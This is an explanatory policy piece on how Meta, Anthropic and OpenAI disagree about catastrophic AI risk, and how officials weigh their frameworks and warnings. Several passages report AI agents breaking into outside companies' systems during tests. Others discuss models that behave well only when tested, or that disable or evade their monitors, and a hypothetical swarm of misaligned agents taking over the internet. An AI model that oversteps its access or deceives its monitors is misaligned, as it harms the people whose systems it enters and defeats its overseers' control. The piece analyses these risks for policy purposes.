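# Conflicting messages about AI risk from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and how officials weigh them

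## What are the companies disagreeing about?

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that, over lunch the same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others questioned Anthropic's Dario Amodei about his public warnings, and that Amodei replied that it was important to be honest.

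That exchange reflects a dispute about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Anthropic warns the public and governments about this risk, Meta has mostly played it down, and OpenAI has gone back and forth on how much to emphasize it. Governments rely on the companies that build the most capable AI systems for much of what they know about those systems, because the companies train them, test them first and choose how much to publish.

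### The basic terms

A frontier developer, often called a "frontier lab" in the press, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or licensed partners, so it can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

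Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, a survey of the position papers that company heads published in July 2026, describes the benefits and risks of releasing model weights openly. Open weights can spread innovation, help network defenders and keep a few companies from monopolising AI. They also leave companies unable to monitor, restrict or recall dangerous capabilities. The argument became more pressing that summer, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance.

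AI could cause catastrophic harm in two ways. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for attacks, for example on computer networks or with biological agents. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can readily stop or correct. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He said that preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Something like loss of control has already happened on a small scale, with damage nowhere near catastrophic. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, though nobody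 had meant them to.

Executives often add serious economic disruption to these two worries. Amodei (2026), for example, listed it alongside loss of control and misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays. Mass unemployment would be grave, but it is a different kind of harm, and a company head who says that AI will destroy jobs is not making a claim about catastrophic risk.

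Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It mainly addresses the risk of losing control of AI, since a model that did exactly what its user wanted would still be dangerous in the hands of an attacker. Some people at the companies doubt that alignment would be enough even to prevent loss of control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes a memo of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

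Most of what outsiders can check comes from two kinds of company document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report published with a particular model that gives the results of its safety tests. Outsiders can compare a system card with the framework to see whether the company followed its own policy, and with the chief executive's speeches to see whether they match the test results. But the company writes both documents and picks the tests, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside reviewers who would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

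### The companies

Three companies are at the centre of the dispute.

| Company | What it sells | Open or closed models | Chief spokespeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising on its social networks, alongside which it offers AI products | Both; it argues for a broad open ecosystem | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude models | Closed | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
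| OpenAI | ChatGPT and access to the models behind it | Mainly closed, though it publicly backs open models too | Sam Altman, chief executive; Greg Brockman, president; Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer |

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and the two now compete. The table alone cannot show whether each company's view of risk simply follows from its business.

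Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, favours common testing, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Elon Musk of xAI supports slower development but, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), is wary of a joint oversight body that would let the big developers lead the rule-making. Nvidia, which sells the chips the others train on, opposes new AI laws, and Huang rallied several companies behind a public letter supporting open weights.

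Employees do not always agree with their company's leadership, so a company's "position" here means what its leaders say and do. More than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other firms signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories included a Meta vice president of AI research. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg came out against a coordinated slowdown. According to the Axios account in Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, which goes much further than either chief executive has.

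### Four questions in one dispute

When a chief executive says that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is overblown, listeners tend to hear an answer to all of the following at once:

- Likelihood: how probable is a catastrophe?
- Difficulty: how hard is alignment?
- Conduct: what should a company do about the risk?
- Rules: what should government require?

The answers influence one another, but none determines the rest, and much of the confusion in the public argument comes from people inferring one answer from another.

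The executives disagree sharply about how likely a disaster is. Huang has dismissed doomsday scenarios as totally unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Amodei calls the risks serious but rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with some fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices that developers and governments make, and that the right choices can make it very small. Reading his warning as a flat prediction of disaster would therefore be a mistake, as would quoting "very small" without the condition.

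The technical question is how hard it is to build AI safely, and public statements contain surprisingly little about it. Amodei has committed himself to one view, that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this assumes good engineering practice and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which Amodei asserts more than he argues for. Extra months of testing and monitoring would make AI meaningfully safer if careful work is enough, but they might help very little if alignment needs an insight that nobody has yet.

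The difficulty of alignment also does not determine how likely a catastrophe is. Even if alignment turns out to be very hard, developers could make a catastrophe unlikely by holding back the models they cannot align. A catastrophe could still be likely if alignment turns out to be easy, because attackers could get hold of capable and obedient models.

The companies agree more about conduct than their speeches suggest. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Zuckerberg holds that each company has both the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace, since it faces "significant liability" if they do harm. Both men accept that a company can and should slow itself down when safety requires it. But Amodei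 and Altman want companies to do this together, with common standards and a common limit on speed, and Zuckerberg does not. His opposition to a joint slowdown is easily mistaken for a claim that alignment is easy, but none of these positions show how hard he thinks it is.

The companies disagree most about rules. Huang says that market forces are enough and that no new laws are needed. Zuckerberg points to legal liability; by 정's account, he does not object to independent evaluation, only to one pace and one set of rules for the whole industry. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements, with common testing and clear incident reporting. Amodei goes further and would let the government block the training or release of a model that exceeds set capability limits without matching safeguards. Some legislators go further still. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have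 a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

Even a single company's practice can differ from the rules it proposes. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A critic could call that inconsistent, but it is also what one would expect from a company that thinks restraint puts it at a disadvantage when rivals don't share it. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

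Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on how difficult alignment is but disagree about rules. Both treat alignment as unsolved but not hopeless. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Altman said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that safety measures were worth the tradeoff. Yet The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

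Anthropic and OpenAI had already differed in their general statements on state law. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at around today's level should not face a "50-state patchwork" of rules, although OpenAI has also said that it supports state laws that strengthen AI safety more broadly. The Massachusetts quarrel is not evidence that the two companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. Similarly, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agreed on independent testing and a US-led body in their July 2026 plans but split over Washington's role.

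Musk, by contrast, says that he has been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time" and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but he distrusts the kind of joint body that others who share his alarm have proposed. Believing that the risk is high does not commit anyone to a particular regulator, and people who believe it is low can still support strict regulation. Few airline passengers, for example, want the rules relaxed because crashes are rare. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, also compared AI with airlines in the Los Angeles Times report on the September agreement, saying that people do not tolerate commercial air crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

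### The officials

Four kinds of official have to decide what to make of all this, and their powers and sources of information differ.

In the United States, the companies try to win over both Congress and the state legislatures. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Congress had passed no new law on the subject by the end of November.

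Executive offices, meaning the president, his advisers and the departments under him, can move faster. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI's blueprint appeared, and President Trump has resisted new regulation, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. These offices are also the companies' customers and sometimes their opponents. According to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, after the company said its technology should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An official in that position is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's warnings.

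Regulators enforce existing law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and unfair competition in AI as in any other industry, but Congress has not set up a regulator for frontier models. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Hassabis instead wants to base his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms pay for their own supervision.

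Government technical institutes employ researchers to test AI models. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart within its National Institute of Standards and Technology. A senator who hears Amodei and Zuckerberg contradict each other can consider their testimony, their published documents, and what rivals and critics say. An institute's researchers can run the model and see what it does if the developer gives them access. In Britain and the United States, developers have mostly done so by voluntary agreement.

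## Does Meta dismiss catastrophic risk?

Meta's reputation for dismissing catastrophic risk comes mainly from remarks made in 2023 and 2024, and the two executives who made the bluntest remarks have since left. Meta now has a safety framework that covers loss of control, and in November 2026 its AI chief warned that humanity might lose control of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, still plays down the danger, but lately he has mostly talked about who should deal with it.

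### What Meta's leaders said from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said at a company event in Paris that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". A month later Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, told BBC radio that the hype had run ahead of the technology and that current models were in many ways "quite stupid". He was defending Meta's release of the weights of its Llama 2 model. In October 2024 LeCun still dismissed the idea that AI could become smart enough to threaten humanity, telling the Wall Street Journal it was "complete B.S."

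LeCun had technical reasons. He argued that models which learn by predicting text cannot plan properly or understand the physical world, and so will not lead to human-level intelligence. He accepted that machines would surpass people one day, but thought engineers could give them goals that kept them subordinate. The first part of his argument depends on the limits of current methods, and Meta's present AI chief thinks those methods can go very far. Clegg left Meta in early 2025, and LeCun left at the end of that year to start his own company, so their remarks are a poor guide to Meta's position now.

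Zuckerberg was more careful even then. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he treated deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk, but thought it reasonable to worry about bioweapons. He also declined to promise that Meta would release every future model openly, saying it would hold a model back if its abilities changed in kind and openness looked irresponsible. In a July 2024 letter defending open models, he classed the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" as unintentional rather than intentional harm, and argued that open systems should be safer on this count because more people can inspect them.

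Zuckerberg's July 2025 text on "personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable assistant for each individual, went further in acknowledging risk. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. But he dwelt on a social danger, contrasting Meta's plan with that of unnamed others who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

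### What Meta has committed to on paper

Meta's first safety framework, published in February 2025, covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises it as a process of threat modelling and testing for deciding who may use a model and whether its development continues. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a longer version and described the section on loss of control as new.

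Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as the revision is called, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off an AI system that matters in the real world, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Meta does not try to list the disasters that might follow. It watches two controls that most paths to disaster would have to break:

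- The ability to judge a model's safety before release. This fails if AI speeds up AI research until new capabilities appear faster than testers can check them, or if a model recognises tests and behaves well only while they last.
- The ability to monitor a model in operation. This fails if the model disables its monitors, or learns what they look for and works around them.

Meta says in a footnote that it assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow once people have lost control in this sense. It also says that loss of control is about as likely with a model used only by its own staff as with a publicly released one. Meta would probably not have published either statement when LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

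Meta's framework covers only harms that meet four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a plausible path to the harm, and the damage must be catastrophic. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. It must also happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Meta says that it uses other processes for harms that unfold gradually or can be partly repaired, so a slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems might well fall outside the framework, at least until it had gone too far to reverse.

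Meta also changed its wording on when it would stop developing a model. Under the 2025 version, it would stop if a model reached the "critical" level and it could not reduce the risk. The 2026 version instead says "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also widened the definition of critical. A model now reaches that level if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one of the disaster scenarios, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would help. More models could therefore trigger the rule, but the rule sounds weaker, and how much weaker depends on the passage. The table of thresholds allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text below it requires complete assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Read strictly, that requirement is still a commitment to halt.

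Meta's executives apply these rules. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its level, and either can approve a release. For critical models, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". In one worked example, Meta tests whether a model refuses requests that could support biological weapons development. A score of 80% safe answers would be acceptable, or 40% when testers use a typical set of techniques for getting round the safeguards, so a model could meet the standard even if more than half of its answers to those testers were unsafe. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says that it may raise them. An unsafe answer on the test is also far from enough to produce a weapon.

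Meta has applied the framework to its Muse Spark models. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the framework's new version, it judged the remaining risks acceptable for use in its own assistant. In July, Meta (2026) reported that the next model version, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the "high" level before safeguards, and that the safeguards brought the risk back to "moderate or lower". The high rating did not apply to loss of control, so it must have concerned cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or both.

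Meta's disclosure went less smoothly with the October release of Muse Wonder, its most capable model at that point. The French article *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau* says the announcement cited a "Meta Super Intelligence Scaling Framework" and promised a full report with further safety evaluations soon. Customers therefore had the model before outsiders had the full evidence. The April framework is loose enough to permit this, as it asks for publication "in a timely manner".

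### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

On 28 July 2026 Zuckerberg published a text in which, according to Axios, he presented widely available personal superintelligence as a safeguard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments control the technology.

The second step was Zuckerberg's post replying to Dario Amodei's September call for companies to slow down together. In the post, he argued that incentives and liability already keep each lab careful. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he also urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people and warned against "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human involvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*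 (2026) reports his commercial argument that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them", so companies have a natural reason to make their models more aligned.

In an October interview with the Financial Times, reprinted by the Irish Times, he again rejected the slowdown. He said that Meta had reached the frontier, was "already working on the next step up", and would probably seem to move quite a bit faster from here.

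His main evidence that companies can restrain themselves is Meta's own conduct. Meta held back Muse, an agent that runs errands such as shopping and booking travel, for several months on safety and security grounds before launching it in September. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Meta probably gave something up by waiting, since Muse soon became the most downloaded app in both American app stores. But an agent with access to people's accounts raises ordinary worries about privacy and fraud, and Meta has not said which problems it fixed or whether any of them bore on catastrophic risk. The delay also applied to the launch, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Meta would stop training a model or using one internally, where, according to its framework, loss of control is just as likely.

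### Alexandr Wang's warning

Meta's clearest statement about catastrophic risk came in an essay that Alexandr Wang, its Chief AI Officer since 2025, posted on X on 22 November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Wang concluded that models would be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his view that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it equally hard to imagine humanity controlling a system a thousand times more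 capable than people in every field.

Wang also called it lazy thinking for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He would count it as a failure even if society willingly handed over its decisions to systems that worked exactly as their developers intended.

The mathematical premise has held up fairly well. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported, citing Scientific American, that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. The step from there to automated AI research is less certain, because research also takes experiments, computing time and judgement about what to try. Wang himself lists experimentation among the things still missing.

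The Free Press Journal also noted that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he criticised. He answered indirectly the next day, after a public backlash. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his follow-up, in which he said the path was not inevitable and gave three pieces of evidence of Meta's restraint: the Muse delay, its part in the White House Accord, and Zuckerberg's call to put the vast majority of computing power into serving customers. None of these is a limit on self-improvement that outsiders could check. Meta has not published the share of its computing power that goes to AI research, and it expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

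Wang's words matter more than another executive's because the framework makes him, as Chief AI Officer, responsible for assigning risk levels and approving releases. A week after his essay, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals for slowing down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes them as a six-week postponement of training at Anthropic and flexible limits on superintelligence from OpenAI. Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang appears to have replied in the following days, even though Wang's essay asked the whole industry to change course.

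### How strong is Meta's argument?

The strongest case for spreading capable AI widely is that whoever controls a vastly superior AI could dominate everyone else, even if the AI was well aligned. On this view, a joint slowdown under common rules would give a few companies and the governments that license them control of the most dangerous technology. It would be safer to spread capable AI widely, so that anyone under attack has a comparable system for defence, and to rely on courts and customers to punish developers who get it wrong.

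The premise about concentrated power is the best of these. It meets this reference's definition of catastrophic risk, because a small group holding permanent power over everyone else would be a lasting loss of control for most of humanity. But Meta's remedy gives people access without control. *Life After Llama* described the closed release of Muse Spark in April as a pivot away from Meta's role as the leading American champion of open weights. Muse Wonder is closed too, and its premium version costs up to $200 a month, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Meta can change or withdraw such a service when it likes. Other large companies can also limit what it does, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse agents from shopping on its site soon after the launch.

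Whether a slowdown would concentrate power depends on its design. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would favour the biggest firms. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller developers catch up, which should ease concerns about gatekeepers. Zuckerberg has argued against a coordinated slowdown in general without distinguishing between these designs.

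The claim that open models help defenders is partly right, but it holds better for computer networks than for biology. Defenders can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker exploits them. Meta acknowledges in its framework that the same skill helps attackers, and commits to studying which side gains more from a given capability. Biological weapons have no quick equivalent of a software patch, and one of the outcomes Meta says it must prevent is the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill, which wide access would make possible. Open release also weakens the safeguards that brought Muse Spark 1.1 back to an acceptable level of risk, because someone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. Meta says it will test for that before an open release. Its framework therefore allows for cases in which wide access is dangerous,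 whereas Zuckerberg argued in July that wide access protects people.

Zuckerberg's September post relies mainly on liability and customers. Customers do punish an assistant that ignores instructions or leaks their data, but they have much less reason to punish one that harms somebody else. In his words, people avoid agents misaligned "with them", and an attacker's ideal agent is aligned with the attacker. When OpenAI's agents broke into the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was not a customer choosing between assistants. A Meta model has also hacked a company during tests. Customers also cannot judge what happens before a product exists, so they would not know if a model being tested inside Meta learned to deceive its monitors.

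Liability is supposed to protect outsiders, and it can lead to large payouts. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US states' claims about child protection and social media addiction, one of the largest legal settlements by an individual American company. But $18 billion was about 1% of the company's $1.8 trillion value and roughly an eighth of its planned capital spending for the year. The settlement also came after the alleged harm, and paying afterwards is little use when harm is irreversible.

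Under any liability system, nobody can collect more than the wrongdoer owns, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 paper and called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $10 billion, but Meta could lose no more than its whole value, so its own expected loss would be at most $1.8 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worth the money to society but not to Meta's shareholders. The gap widens as the possible disaster grows, so liability is weakest for the risks in dispute here.

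Other industries suggest the same thing. Governments set safety standards for household appliances even though their makers face lawsuits and demanding customers. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new AI rules in October, he complained that washing machines face more safety rules than AI does, according to a Reuters round-up.

Competition can also discourage caution. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, used game theory to argue that a coordinated effort fails if one party declines to join, and that Meta had declined. A company that would slow down if its rivals did may refuse to do so alone, because it would lose customers and gain little extra safety. Zuckerberg's Muse example shows that a company will sometimes accept that trade-off, but the delay was a few months on a consumer product, and Meta was already behind its rivals.

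### Meta's answers to the four questions

Meta agrees with its critics on most of how developers should act. It accepts that a developer should test for catastrophic capabilities, publish the results and hold back any model it cannot make safe. Someone could fairly doubt how firmly Meta will keep to these principles.

Meta is dismissive of rules. Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and the company refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does accept voluntary commitments, including the accord Zuckerberg helped draft.

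Meta avoids saying how likely catastrophe is. In his October interview Zuckerberg declined to give a figure for P(doom), the industry's term for the probability that AI leads to mass destruction. That is defensible, since nobody can calculate it, but he has offered no rougher estimate either. Wang's statement that control is "hard to imagine" in some circumstances also does not fit easily with his chief executive's calm.

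Meta's answer on the difficulty of alignment is the least settled. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that he was closer to believing that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" than that it will "just go do its own thing". That amounts to saying alignment is fairly easy, and he gave no technical argument for it. Meta's framework calls both testing AI models and studying loss of control "nascent", and it lists a scenario in which a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Zuckerberg has not explained which normal guardrails would catch such a model.

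## What does Anthropic warn of, and has it acted on its warnings?

Anthropic thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, and explained why in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before the company opened its Claude model to customers. The document is still the clearest statement on the question from any of the three companies. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that doing so could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divided that range into three scenarios and described its own job in each.

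| Scenario | How hard alignment turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient; the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with the social risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
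| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous systems |

The existing methods Anthropic meant were reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better-rated ones, and its own Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles. The company added that in a "near-pessimistic" world, the right course might be to halt AI progress while everyone worked on safety.

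Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. A model that passes even very hard tests may be aligned, or it may be behaving well only for the test, as in the scenario Meta lists. More tests of the same kind will not show which. This is why Anthropic invested heavily in interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. It also concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic world unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

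Anthropic does not appear to have said since then which scenario it thinks we are in, but Amodei's statements fit the intermediate one. He says that the right choices can make the risks very small, which rules out the pessimistic scenario. He also fears that misaligned agents could soon cause catastrophic damage, which is hard to reconcile with the optimistic one. His senior researchers differ in emphasis. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Evan Hubinger, another safety lead, had argued two months earlier that it remained a hard problem. He thinks today's models behave fairly well because nobody has yet had to supervise systems much more capable than their supervisors.

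The burden of proof has shifted, though. In 2023 Anthropic planned to allow for the worst until it had evidence otherwise. Under Amodei's promise to stop if the company ever loses its belief in safe AI, it now continues until something changes its mind. Anthropic may think it has the evidence it wanted, but thezvi argues that Amodei neither supports the belief well enough nor explains why he would notice if he were wrong. Anthropic's 2023 position supports the second criticism, since the company expected the signs of a pessimistic world to be "sudden and hard to spot".

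### The warnings

In September 2025, Amodei told an Axios event in Washington that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Two years earlier he had given a range of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Neither figure came from a calculation. The later one also leaves unclear what counts as "badly" and how much of the danger comes from misuse, loss of control or economic upheaval. It is consistent with his claim that the right choices would make the risk very small only if he thinks there is a fair chance that people will choose badly. The 25% therefore reflects his view of companies and governments at least as much as his view of alignment.

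Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, focused on the technical worry in an October 2025 essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared AI systems to a real and mysterious creature rather than a simple and predictable machine. He wrote that newer models showed signs of recognizing when they were being tested and were beginning to contribute to the design of their successors. Clark was optimistic that people could align AI with enough effort but did not think success was certain. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve Anthropic and shut out smaller rivals.

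Anthropic's leaders have also tried to distance themselves from people who expect the worst. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. He criticised "doomerism", meaning the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Hubinger was blunter that September: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

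In June 2026 Anthropic began asking for powers to deal with the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, and that its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown. On 10 June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but slow tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for cybersecurity risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do AI research. This went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

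*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. In it, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike the 25% figure, this warning has a timeframe and a mechanism, but it is still hard to check because it concerns what such a swarm would be able to do.

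Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them to learn about the risks of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" of insight, and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

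1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives them ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

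Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei urged companies to set common standards without waiting for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had once promised more than that. In *Core Views* it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made such commitments in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stronger protections against theft and misuse. If its models outgrew those protections, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models until the protections caught up. Other leading developers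 soon published frameworks of their own.

An early sign that the terms could change came in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The company's 2023 policy had committed it to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The lapse was small, since Anthropic did apply the level 3 protections, but it showed that the company could change a commitment before it came due.

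The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and now promises to hold back only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone.

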